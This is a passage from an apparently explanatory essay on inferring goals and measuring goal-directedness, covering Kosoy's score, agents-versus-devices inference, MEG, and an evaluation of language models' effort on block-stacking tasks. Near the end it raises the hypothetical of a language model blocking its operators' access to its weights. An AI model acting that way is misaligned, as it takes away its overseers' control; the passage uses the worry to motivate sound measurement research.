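The term D(ζ₀‖ζ) is Kosoy's penalty for complicated beliefs. ζ₀ is a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to environments that are simpler to describe and easier to compute, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty is infinite for beliefs that rule out something ζ₀ allows, so an agent can't get a high score by being certain that the floor will explode.

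(As written, the charge seems too low for people who are only nearly certain. Suppose ζ gives a probability of 99.9 per cent to "any departure from π ends in disaster" and divides the rest as ζ₀ does. D is then at most about 10 bits, however complex π is, so a long and pointless routine could get a high score. The later version of the measure avoids this by using a fixed prior.)

Kosoy then realised that description length could work without the other resources. The unbounded version of her definition replaces C with K and takes ζ₀ to be the Solomonoff prior, a simplicity prior over all computable environments. The weighted mixture of these environments is not computable, even though each environment is. No program can carry out "the optimal policy for U and ζ₀", so that description does not give a short program for the policy. If no computable policy does as well as π, then g is infinite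 and Kosoy calls π perfectly goal-directed. Any policy that a program can produce has a finite description length and therefore a finite g.

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) had already proposed measuring any machine's intelligence by, roughly, the reward its policy can expect across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Legg and Hutter took the use of rewards from animal research, where experimenters cannot explain the task and instead give food for the right behaviour. Their measure therefore takes the goal as given, while Kosoy's involves searching for one.

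Kosoy also objects that their measure depends heavily on the programming language. AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, gets the top score on the measure, but in some languages it repeats one action forever because it expects any other action to lead to an inescapable hell. Changing the language alters g by at most a constant, but this guarantee is useful only for policies whose g is much larger than the constant.

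### A reward that copies the policy

A commenter asked Kosoy about a reward function that gives the agent reward only if it has so far done exactly what a policy π would do. The commenter thought of this function as a wrapper around the policy. Any deterministic policy is optimal for its own wrapper, which is hardly more complex than the policy.

Kosoy answered that "hardly more complex" is far too complex for her purposes, because a high g requires a utility function much simpler than π. The wrapper's utility function is about as complex as π (C(U) ≈ C(π)), so its g is about 0.

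The commenter then pointed out that one can recover the policy from the wrapper by checking which action it rewards. Any trick that shortens the wrapper therefore shortens the policy too, so C(π) can exceed C(U) by only a small constant. This makes it unclear how a policy could ever be much more complex than its utility function.

Kosoy agreed that this could not happen with the wrapper, which is why her definition rejects it. This can happen with a utility function that is not built from the policy, such as one that rewards winning at chess. A policy can have a high g if such a goal exists for it. If only the wrapper works, the policy counts as unintelligent, even though it satisfies the wrapper perfectly.

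### From a score to probabilities

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which develops a theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, contains a later version of the measure. Instead of looking for the simplest policy that does as well as the observed one, it asks how often a random policy would do as well:

g = −log₂(share of random policies that do at least as well)

If a random policy has a 1 in 2²⁰ (about one in a million) chance of doing as well as the observed policy, g is 20 bits. When simpler policies are more probable, this measure is close to the earlier version. A policy with a complexity of 30 bits then has a probability of about 2⁻³⁰, so if it does as well as the observed policy, g cannot be much more than 30 bits.

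*PreDCA* describes Kosoy's plan for a machine that works out who its user is and then pursues the user's goals. It turns g into a probability for each utility function:

P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / (share of random policies that do at least as well at U)

The numerator favours simple goals, and the denominator favours goals that the observed policy achieves unusually well. The logarithm of the expression is g − K(U), which also measures how agent-like something is. Without K(U), the penalty for complex goals, a table would score very highly as an agent, because nothing could better achieve the goal of being exactly that table.

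(In words, *PreDCA* describes the share as the policies that do worse, but the formula counts those that do at least as well. Dividing by the share that do worse would penalise skill.)

The formula leaves open how to draw the random policies, and this choice can determine the answer. Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no choices and the shortest program for its policy has 40 bits. The system's real goal takes 10 bits to describe, and one policy in 2²⁰ does at least as well at it. A rival, the copying goal, rewards exactly the observed choices and takes about 40 bits to describe, ignoring the few bits needed to turn the policy's program into a goal.

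| | Real goal | Copying goal |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the goal | 10 bits | 40 bits |
| Share that do as well, if all policies are equally likely | 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| Resulting weight | 2¹⁰ | 2⁶⁰ |
| Share that do as well, if simpler policies are likelier | 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻⁴⁰ |
| Resulting weight | 2¹⁰ | 1 |

If all policies are equally likely, the formula favours the copying goal by 2⁵⁰ to 1, because only one sequence of choices in 2¹⁰⁰ satisfies it. If simpler policies are likelier, the observed policy has a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁰. The copying goal then gains only about 40 bits for being hard to achieve, which its 40-bit penalty cancels, and the formula favours the real goal by about 1,000 to 1. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* recommends a simplicity prior for the random policies, and in this example that choice reverses the result.

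The table assumes that the real goal is equally hard to match under both ways of drawing policies, which may not hold. If the goal were to say yes as often as possible, a very short program would achieve it perfectly, and a large share of the simplicity-weighted policies would do equally well. The real goal beats the copying goal only if fewer than one policy in 2¹⁰ does as well as the observed one. More generally, g must exceed the length of the goal. A policy with modest competence can therefore reveal a simple goal, but revealing a complicated one takes much more competence.

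There are so many possible goals that a policy will be good at some of them by luck. Suppose its rank on an unrelated goal is random. It is then among the best 2⁻²⁰ of policies for about one unrelated goal in 2²⁰, and for those goals the formula multiplies the weight by 2²⁰, so the rarity and the bonus cancel. Adding up every degree of luck down to 2⁻⁴⁰ gives all the unrelated goals together a weight of at most about 40 × ln 2, or 28. That is small compared with the real goal's 1,024, though goals related to the real one are harder to dismiss. Kosoy likewise conjectures that chance rarely produces intelligence. If a random process generates policies, she expects their average g to grow no faster than the complexity of the process.

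### Whether a capable policy has only one goal

Kosoy conjectured that intelligent agents have well-defined priors and utility functions. She considered this especially important because it opposes Armstrong's view.

Formally, she claims that for a given pair (U, ζ) and tolerance ε, some level of g is high enough to make the goal nearly unique. This means that if a policy reaches that level for both (U, ζ) and a rival pair, then a policy that is optimal for the rival pair loses at most ε of the best achievable U. The two utility functions may differ, but a helper who optimised for the rival would still serve U almost perfectly. By the standard of Skalse and Abate, the remaining ambiguity would be harmless for that helper.

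A reader objected that this would not let anyone infer U, because two different utility functions can have the same optimal policy. The reader added that this was a basic result in economics and decision theory, not Armstrong's discovery. Kosoy replied that the aim is to act well for an unknown U, not necessarily to identify it. If the observed policy is already optimal, a helper can copy it. She hoped for a result about a policy that is the best possible with limited computing power, which would let a helper with more power pursue the same goal better. In the same reply, she said she now thought her formal statement was false, though another version might work.

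She did not explain what was wrong with it, but a goal that is only part of the real one seems to refute it. Suppose U is the average of an agent's success in medicine and in mathematics, and that both are extremely hard. An agent that is brilliant at both has a high g for U, but also for the goal of success in medicine alone, because any policy that matches it in medicine must be complex. Yet a policy that is optimal for medicine alone can neglect mathematics entirely and lose half of U. Requiring a higher g does not help, because the agent's g is infinite for both goals if no computable policy can match it in either subject.

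The probability formula does better here. Suppose each subject takes 5 bits to describe and one policy in 2²⁰ matches the agent's skill in it. If skill in one subject doesn't help in the other, about one policy in 2⁴⁰ matches the agent in both. The full goal then has a weight of 2⁴⁰⁻¹⁰ = 2³⁰, while medicine alone has a weight of 2²⁰⁻⁵ = 2¹⁵. The full goal gets more weight because it accounts for more of the agent's skill.

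Goals that an agent pursues as a means to something else are a harder problem. The reader who proposed combining simplicity with effectiveness gave the example of maximising entropy, or disorder, but money is more familiar. Suppose the system in the table collects money to achieve its 10-bit goal. If "have money" takes 6 bits and one policy in 2¹⁸ collects as much, the subgoal has a weight of 2¹², four times that of the real goal. A helper who mistook the subgoal for the real goal would help the system collect a lot of money but might never let it spend any.

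Watching how the system spends its money can reveal that having money is only a subgoal. A policy that hoards money ends up with more than one that spends it, so many more policies match the system at "have money" once the choices include chances to spend. An observer who knows the complete policy has this evidence. But the subgoal can be adjusted to fit the spending, for example by counting the money the system has right before it starts to spend. The adjusted subgoal takes a few extra bits to describe, and whether that is enough for the real goal to score higher again depends on the numbers.

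Different beliefs can also leave the goal ambiguous. The two farmers make identical bets on the weather, and the policies that do at least as well as those bets are the same for both farmers. Only the complexity of their beliefs and utility functions can therefore separate them, not their competence.

### What the score assumes about competence

The sign-flipped twin's goal scores far lower than the real goal. If only one policy in 2²⁰ does as well at U as the given policy, nearly every policy does at least as well as it at −U. In the numerical example, the twin's goal has a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰, compared with 2¹⁰ for the real goal, so the odds against the twin are about a million to one.

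These odds come from the formula's assumption that success at something is evidence of wanting it, not from the behaviour. An observer who believed that people reliably bring about what they hate could instead divide by the share of policies that do at least as badly, and would favour the twin by about the same odds. Armstrong and Mindermann would call Kosoy's choice a normative assumption. It is a very reasonable one, but it is a precise version of the kind of assumption that their theorem about planners shows to be necessary, so her argument does not contradict the theorem.

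The same choice makes it hard to identify mistakes from the score. Suppose a system would be among the best 2⁻³⁰ of policies at its 10-bit goal, but a harmful habit lowers it to the best 2⁻²⁰. The observer can instead treat the habit as something the system wants, which adds 5 bits to the goal's description. If one policy in 2²⁸ does as well at the combined goal, that goal's weight is 2²⁸⁻¹⁵ = 2¹³, against 2²⁰⁻¹⁰ = 2¹⁰ for the real goal, so the wrong account scores eight times higher. Similarly, a person who locked themselves out of the house regularly enough could be scored as wanting to do so. In general, the habit is treated as a preference whenever describing it takes fewer bits than the skill it accounts for.

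The score has a similar problem with short-sightedness. In Kosoy's definition, the program for a utility function also specifies the discount factor, and a factor of 0.25 is low enough to make the choices in reading B optimal. In a larger environment where the score could distinguish between such accounts, a helper relying on it would tend to mistake a short-sighted planner for someone who cares little about the future, and so leave them alone.

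Kosoy doubts that human irrationality is a deep obstacle. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she suspects that much of the research on it would not replicate, and points out that people who learn they are behaving irrationally tend to change, unless the matter is too small to be worth the effort. To her, this suggests that their errors come from limited information, limited computing power or noise, rather than from what they want. A complete policy includes this evidence, since it covers what a person does after somebody points out a mistake. A goal that includes the mistake should need extra bits to account for the person then stopping. This argument works less well for mistakes that nobody has noticed or that people defend.

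A commenter on Armstrong's article raised the harder case of human actions that, through effects nobody understands, make a terrible future more likely than random actions would. Should a machine conclude that people want that future? Kosoy's measures reduce this danger because they average a policy's results over many possible environments, not just the actual one. But the observer then has to know what people would do in all those environments.

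The goals of weak agents remain hard to identify even if their mistakes are random. A person with complicated values needs a large g before those values outscore the copying goal, and nobody has measured g or the complexity of those values for a human being. Kosoy does not require people to be perfect agents. She suspects that the utility function becomes somewhat ambiguous when g is finite, but thinks one could probably settle the ambiguity arbitrarily or with a rule that avoids risk. An arbitrary choice would be safe between two ways of writing the same goal, but not between the goal of getting money and the goal the money is meant to serve.

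Kosoy has also qualified the claim that her measure needs only behaviour, describing the first version as purely behavioural and the later one as far from it. In the later theory, an agent can run programs on a computer, and its policy includes which programs it runs and how it responds to their output. She compares this part of the policy to the agent's conscious thoughts. Someone who saw only the agent's outward actions would lack part of the policy that the later score requires.

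## Measuring whether a policy has a goal at all

The theorem that every reward function fits every policy applies to a falling stone as well as to a person. One can pair the stone's path with the goal of reaching the ground or of avoiding it, and the theorem gives no reason to think the stone is less likely than the person to have a goal. Kosoy's score helps because it is low for a policy that no simple goal explains. Other researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness without her theory of agents, and most start from an idea of Daniel Dennett's.

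### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. In the design stance, which the measures below leave out, we use what the thing was designed to do. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will act on them. Dennett holds that we are justified in attributing goals to a thing when doing so helps us predict it.

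*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares goal-based and mechanical descriptions in three examples. Newton's laws explain why a stone's path is a parabola, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The goal-based description works better for the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. "It wants to win" is short and predicts the network's moves well, while a mechanical description is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

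The network plays at a high level even without searching ahead, so it would fail the condition of Armstrong's reader, who thought that only systems that predict the consequences of their moves have reward functions. It does have a goal by Dennett's standard, because the intentional stance depends on how well attributing a goal to a system predicts its behaviour, not on how the system chooses its moves.

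*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes testing whether a system's internal state changes as a rational agent's beliefs would, and whether its actions are the best ones given those beliefs and a goal. This test gives a yes-or-no answer without comparing predictions, but it requires access to the internal state, which a policy does not include.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice between stances into a calculation. A device is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, and an agent is a goal combined with a planner. The observer gives each kind of explanation a prior probability of 1/2 and then applies Bayes' rule:

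P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the average probability of the observed behaviour across all the agents under consideration, with each agent weighted by its prior probability. M_device is the same average for devices.

The simplicity prior is the natural prior for devices, but Orseau and colleagues point out that a general-purpose programming language can also express a planner. One can therefore rewrite any agent as a device by adding a fixed number of bits, so the agent explanation can never win by more than that number. Penalising devices for running time weakens this limit, but because agents' planning time is not penalised, everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by, for example, doubling the length penalty on goals, though the behaviour itself does not show how large the compensation should be.

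For their experiments they used much smaller classes of explanation. A system moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device responds only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move, which gives 24 possible contexts and about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. Devices may also depart from their rule at random. An agent wants one of the four balloons, each equally likely beforehand. Its planner takes one of the best moves with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and every ε from 0 to 1 is equally likely. (Engineers call this planner ε-greedy, but it looks ahead all the way to the balloon, unlike the greedy planner in reading B.)

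Suppose a system takes 19 steps along a corridor towards one balloon. Each step is the only best move for reaching it, and no other balloon lies in that direction. Averaged over ε, an agent that wants this balloon takes this walk with probability 1/20. One agent in four wants it, so M_agent is about 1/80. If the context is the same at every step, M_device is 1/1,540, because the devices spread their probability over four moves instead of over "best" and "not best". The odds are 19 to 1 in favour of an agent. With 400 possible goals instead of four, and none of the new ones in the same direction, M_agent falls to 1/8,000 and the odds become 5 to 1 in favour of a device.

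The table gives the results for six paths. The two middle columns show minus the natural logarithm of the probability, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device, over 100 million to 1 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device, over 10 million to 1 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent, about 900 to 1 |
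| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent, about 100,000 to 1 |
| Changing target on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent, over 100 trillion to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device, about 12 to 1 |

Most of these verdicts match common sense. The clumsy route counts as stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple reflex would not have been enough.

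For the changing target, Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, as people do. Without this assumption, the agent's figure is 92.1, and the odds favour the device by about a trillion to 1. The same path is overwhelming evidence for an agent or for a device, depending on whether the observer thinks agents can switch goals.

The random path shows a different limit. A system that picks each of four moves with equal probability takes any particular path of 100 steps with probability 4⁻¹⁰⁰, which would appear in the table as 138.6. Both kinds of explanation do worse than this, but the method can only choose between those two.

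### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how goal-directed a policy is, rather than a test of whether it has a goal. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the amount by which assuming a goal improves predictions of the policy's behaviour over chance.

The predictions come from the Boltzmann planner with a bonus for varied choices, the version that Cao and colleagues study. Let β be 1/λ, so that a higher β means steadier choices. At β = 0 the planner chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches perfection. MacDermott and colleagues also allow negative values, for which the planner prefers worse actions. If π_β is the resulting policy for a utility function U, and each decision offers k actions, then

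MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( log π_β(a|s) − log(1/k) ) ]

The sum runs over all the decisions in an episode, and E_π averages over the situations that the observed policy actually reaches.

Maximising over β means an agent doesn't have to be competent to count as goal-directed. Of all the policies that achieve a given expected utility, π_β is the most random, so the prediction assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does. Maximising also makes the measure independent of the utility function's units. If β were fixed at 1, a mouse that always runs to the cheese would seem more strongly directed at a utility function if we doubled all its values.

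Suppose an agent makes one choice between two actions and takes the better one 90 per cent of the time. The best β gives a planner that does the same. Using logarithms to base 2, its average log-probability is

0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1 = −0.47

Guessing at random gives −1, so the score is 0.53 bits. An agent that always takes the better action scores 1 bit, one that takes it 80 per cent of the time scores 0.28, and one that tosses a coin scores 0. Scores add up over decisions, so ten separate choices like the first would give 5.3 bits. MEG therefore measures the total evidence for a goal, which can be greater in a large problem than in a small one.

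An agent that takes the better action only 10 per cent of the time also scores 0.53 bits, because a negative β predicts it equally well. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a utility function by any number except 0 leaves the score unchanged, so a goal and its negative always get the same score. MEG can therefore show that cheese matters to the mouse's movements, but not whether the mouse seeks it or flees from it.

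They note that one could make the score negative when the policy does worse than chance. The first agent would then score +0.53 and the second −0.53. This seems sensible, but like Kosoy's score it assumes that success is evidence of a goal.

The measure also treats mistakes as noise, so it can miss a goal that someone pursues with systematic mistakes. With a discount factor of 0.9, the person who starts the morning by choosing the snack scores 1 bit under reading A's rewards, because a high β predicts the snack almost perfectly. Under reading B's rewards, no value of β makes the snack more likely than the office, since the planner goes to the office to get the pay if β is positive and to leave without it if β is negative. The best prediction is then a coin toss, so the person scores 0 on reading B's goal even if that is the goal they really have.

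### When the goal is unknown

An observer may suspect that a system has a goal without knowing which. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that might be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown way. The observer then chooses the variables that the goal might concern, such as those preferences, and takes the highest score over all the utility functions that depend on them:

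MEG_T(π) = max over U on T of MEG_U(π)

The variables T must not include the system's own actions. Otherwise the reward function from the greedy pair, which rewards whatever the policy does, gives every deterministic policy the maximum score. For example, measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would tell us little. Kosoy excludes such goals by penalising their length, whereas MacDermott and colleagues let the observer choose variables that rule them out.

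Choosing the variables doesn't separate final goals from intermediate ones. Suppose an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow. Any utility function about next week can then be turned into one about tomorrow by giving each of tomorrow's states the expected utility it leads to. Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so the score for tomorrow is at least as high as the score for next week. MacDermott and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an observer can find evidence of a goal without looking far into the future. But a person who earns money in order to spend it may score as highly for earning as for spending.

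The measure was tested in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff along the top row, while wind pushes it towards the cliff 30 per cent of the time. In one experiment, the target was enlarged from one square to four, and the best policy for each size was scored. When the goal was treated as unknown, a small neural network was trained to find the utility function that best predicted the behaviour.

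| Target squares | Score for the true goal | Score for an unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger target is easier to hit, so hitting it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The score still rises slightly at the last step. The unknown-goal score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest target squares, and a narrower goal that includes only those squares predicts its path better than the true goal does. In the first row, the unknown-goal score should be at least as high as the known-goal score if the network can represent the true goal. It is lower, which suggests that the search did not find the best utility function. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the search guarantees only a lower bound.

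In the other experiment they made some of the agent's moves random. When 10 per cent were random, the score was 2.4 for the true goal and 26.1 for an unknown goal. At 50 per cent the scores were 0.2 and 2.9, and at 90 per cent both were below 0.1. The score of 2.4 is probably so low because they assumed a Boltzmann planner, which rarely makes serious mistakes, whereas an agent that errs at random is as likely to step off a cliff as to take a harmless detour. Orseau and colleagues' planner, which also errs at random, would have fitted the agent much better.

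The score also depends on where the policy goes. Two policies that differ only in their first move may spend the rest of the episode in different parts of the environment and get very different scores. An observer who knows the complete policy can run it from many starting points, but still has to decide how much weight to give each one.

### Separating effort from ability

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it isn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's capabilities towards a given goal, and measure it by

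(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of capabilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the system makes full use of what it can do, and 0 means it does only as well as chance. Unlike MEG, this score is negative for a system that does worse than chance.

They tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower. It could measure any block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent.

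To estimate a model's ability, they had it measure the height of a single block and recorded its errors. A simulation then added errors of this size to the true heights of the blocks in the tower task, picked the two that seemed tallest and recorded their true combined height. The average over 10,000 simulations is the height one would expect if the model measured as carefully in the tower task as it did with a single block.

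Suppose that, in a set of four blocks, two chosen at random have an average combined height of 15 centimetres, and the two tallest add up to 17. A model that measures well enough that its towers should average 16.8 centimetres builds towers that average 16.2. Its score is its gain over random choice, 1.2, divided by the gain its measuring skill should allow, 1.8, which is 0.67. A less accurate model whose towers should average 16 centimetres, and do, scores 1 even though its towers are shorter.

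Everitt and colleagues ran every model 30 times on each combination of task and number of blocks. The other main tasks were to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build such towers despite random disturbances and distracting text, and to do all of this without knowing the heights. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so.

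Conversation length was not the main reason the models fell short of their abilities. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time within a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to organise the work themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not nearly to the level that its measuring skill allowed. The models ranked roughly the same across the four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly general about each model. All eight models date from early 2025 or before, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's replies.

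The method assumes that models use more of their ability on small tasks than on large ones. A model that used equally little of its ability on both would score 1. A low score is also ambiguous, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, because developers may have trained the model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and such a model may be fully directed at a different goal. A low score shows that the model doesn't do all it can for the goal in the prompt, but not whether the reason is its planner or its reward function.

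Another way to allow for ability is to change the task without changing its difficulty. Arghal and colleagues mirrored, rotated and transposed their mazes and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the language model's performance, so its errors don't seem to come from the particular layouts. They also built mazes with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, slightly less often than the 76 per cent in the same mazes without a key, but 76 per cent of its moves were optimal, slightly more than the 74 per cent without one. The differences are small, and they conflict on whether the key made the model more or less goal-directed.

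### Whether the answer depends on the observer

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that measuring a system's agency requires first choosing a frame of reference. They start from a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it, and argue that each condition depends on a prior choice. On the boundary, for instance, the physicist Niels Bohr observed that a stick in a person's hand can count as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on what they are doing with it.

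For goals, Abel and colleagues argue that one can explain any system's behaviour as the pursuit of something. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees can be said to have the goal of keeping it there, and a rock can be said to have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Ruling these out requires a principle about which goals are meaningful, and they consider the choice of principle arbitrary. They describe the argument as philosophical and say they have no formal proof.

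The thermostat is a problem for MEG. The goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees predicts its output perfectly, so it gets the maximum score. MEG compares those predictions only with chance, and predictions of any predictable system beat chance. Orseau and colleagues' method can do better here because it also considers descriptions of the system as a device, and "always output 20" is a very simple one.

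Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They imagine a mouse in a maze without cheese, where looking for cheese is indistinguishable from wandering about. MEG gives every behaviour in this maze a score of 0 for cheese, and they object that all behaviours are then equally goal-directed. I don't find this troubling, because a score of 0 correctly means that this maze provides no evidence, and a maze with cheese might provide some.

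Their point about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger. A complete policy helps distinguish these goals, since it specifies what the mouse does when there are two pieces of cheese or when it has just eaten. But the observer still has to decide which of these situations to include and how finely to describe the outcomes.

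Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it must work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on how the other reasons, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable unless the observer makes strong assumptions about both. They conclude that measuring a system shows only how it relates to the model somebody uses to describe it.

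One can accept most of this and still regard the measurements as objective. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but two people who agree on the frame will agree on how fast a train is moving. Similarly, once an observer has fixed the possible goals, the planner, the alternatives and the test situations, whether the goal predicts the behaviour better than the alternatives is a matter of fact. Anyone can repeat the calculation for the 19 steps along the corridor and get odds of 19 to 1. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive power might serve as a principle for choosing between frames. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools, provided people state their assumptions.

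Physicists can convert a speed from one frame of reference to another, but nobody has a rule for converting a goal-directedness score from one set of assumptions to another. The best available substitute is to check whether a verdict stays the same when the assumptions change within reason. An observer who began by thinking agents a thousand times likelier than devices would still conclude that the system running in circles is a device. Starting with devices a thousand times likelier than agents would narrowly reverse the verdict that the system that went straight to the balloon is an agent. The system that changed its target fails a more basic check, because the verdict on it depends on what the observer means by an agent.

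The purpose of the measurement can settle some of the remaining choices. Rajcic and Søgaard mention the worry that a language model might try to block its operators' access to the model's weights. An observer with that worry has good reason to choose access as the variable and to test situations in which the model could affect it. A high score would be important whether or not one calls the result a goal, although an observer using MEG would still have to check whether the model was blocking or protecting access. A low score would be only partly reassuring, because the observer might have chosen the wrong situations.

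## Assumptions and evidence that narrow the choice

Even a measure of goal-directedness assumes something about how goals lead to behaviour. Kosoy's score counts success as evidence of a goal, and MEG treats mistakes as noise. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed other assumptions that are more specific to people, and some exclude many more compatible pairs. These assumptions also bring a new risk, because an observer who assumes a slightly wrong planner can infer a very wrong reward function.

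### Charity

In the 1970s the philosopher Donald Davidson asked how anyone could understand a speaker of a completely unknown language. Suppose a stranger calls out the same word whenever it rains. The word might mean "rain", or it might mean "sunshine" if the stranger is wrong about the weather every time. The observer hears only the word, and the stranger's choice of word depends on both its meaning and the stranger's beliefs. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, is to assume that most of what the stranger believes is true, as far as the observer can judge. This rules out the "sunshine" reading, in which an odd meaning and a false belief cancel out like the two minus signs in a sign-flipped twin.

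David Lewis also covered desires in "Radical Interpretation" (1974). He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and trying to work out from them what Karl believes, wants and means by his words. Two of Lewis's principles bear on planners and reward functions. The rationalisation principle requires that the beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis's own principle of charity requires that they be the ones we think he ought to have, or the ones we would have had in his place. This allows for honest mistakes, because someone with misleading evidence ought to believe something false.

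In the snack example, the rationalisation principle excludes the indifferent pair, since a person who wants nothing has no reason to take the snack. It also excludes the anti-greedy pair and the twins of readings A and B, whose planners pursue what the person hates. It does not exclude the greedy pair, because someone who wants to do exactly what they do has a reason for every action. We need charity about desires to exclude that pair, since few of us would want to take a snack merely because our policy prescribes it. Charity about beliefs helps with the person who thinks the road to the office is closed. That belief is plausible if they saw a barrier there yesterday, but much less so if they have just watched a bus drive through.

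Readings A and B both give the person ordinary desires, but the rationalisation principle favours A, whose planner makes no mistakes. An observer who relies on it will tend to mistake a real weakness for a taste. Lewis gave no weights for balancing the principles against each other, so two careful interpreters could still disagree. But he was confident that the right set of constraints would leave no serious ambiguity. If someone proved that two very different accounts of Karl satisfied all his principles perfectly, he would conclude that he had not yet found all the principles. This is faith in interpretation, and the helper with the car cannot use it to decide what to do.

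Charity also makes the observer's own opinions the standard, as Lewis accepted. This is reasonable when the observer and Karl are very similar, but it is a poor guide to whether a language model wants the useless keys it picks up.

### A fixed list of biases

A more precise approach is to list the mistakes people are known to make and calculate which combination of mistakes and desires best explains their behaviour. The restaurant study mentioned earlier, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), does this for agents who may have false beliefs about which restaurants are open, who choose somewhat randomly, and who may discount the future inconsistently.

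The inconsistency comes from hyperbolic discounting, in which an outcome d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. A larger k means more impatience. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days take the $100 rather than wait one more day for the $110. A naive agent plans as if its present valuations will last, while a sophisticated agent predicts the change and plans around it.

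In the study's main example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut store on the way, and ends up eating donuts. She could have gone to a nearer branch of the donut chain, so a steady taste for donuts does not explain her walk. The table uses made-up figures with k = 1 to show how naive planning can explain it. Donuts give 10 on arrival and −9 one step later, while the cafe gives 0 on arrival and 8 one step later.

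| Plan | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Value one step from the second donut store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut store | 3 | 0.7 | – |
| Second donut store | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Cafe by the short route | 6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Cafe by the long route | 8 | 0.8 | – |

At the start the cafe looks best, so Alice sets off by the short route. When she is one step from the second donut store, the donuts look better and she goes in. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated. She knows that the short route would end in donuts worth 0.5 to her now, so she takes the long route and reaches the cafe.

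Evans and colleagues infer from Alice's walk that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than donuts, because she headed for it, but not very much more, because she didn't resist the donuts.

They also gave their program three walks by one agent who ate donuts twice and took Beth's long route to the cafe once. A model without inconsistent discounting infers that the agent prefers donuts and has to treat the cafe visit as noise. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54 per cent agreed, though the margin of error includes an even split. In another experiment, 120 people saw evidence that Alice and Beth each liked the cafe, then rated several explanations of their walks. They rated temptation highest. When other participants had not seen such evidence and the agent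 might not know what was open, they more often mentioned false beliefs or a preference for one of the two donut stores. The model's ranking was similar, because temptation explains these walks only within a narrow range of utilities.

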